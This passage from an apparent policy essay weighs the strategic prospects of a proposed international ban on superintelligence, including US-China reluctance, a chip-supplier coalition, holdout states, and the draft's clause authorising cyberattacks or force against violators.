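The plan's weakness is that neither government wants the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to stop AI development. They outline a gradual path that begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The first steps would need no ratification, so no legislature could delay them, but either government could abandon them without breaking a treaty.

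Supporters of a broader coalition can answer that other states should not have to wait for two reluctant governments. They could start with a low count threshold, build an inspection system, and put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. This approach worked with the United States under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle restrict the supply of chips to both large powers.

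A ban on superintelligence that started without China and the United States would have serious limits. Its members would have about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and they would be restraining themselves while the leading developers continued. The chip-producing countries depend heavily on the United States for trade or defence, so they might not use their leverage against it. Starting without the two powers makes more sense for rules on how people use AI, or for preparing inspection methods that a later agreement could adopt.

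Others oppose binding limits altogether, and some of their objections appear in the draft. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the risk of extinction is at least 10 per cent if development continues. A government that considers the risk negligible would see mostly drawbacks. It would also object to the clause allowing members to use cyberattacks, and military force as a last resort, against any state, member or not, that tries to build superintelligence.

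Such a government would be a sincere holdout, like India with the test ban. If it were China or the United States, a clause requiring its ratification would let it block the agreement indefinitely, and supporters would have to compensate it for everything it expected to lose from restraint. Without that requirement, the agreement could take effect, but its members would be limiting their own AI development while one of the two leading countries continued without those limits.
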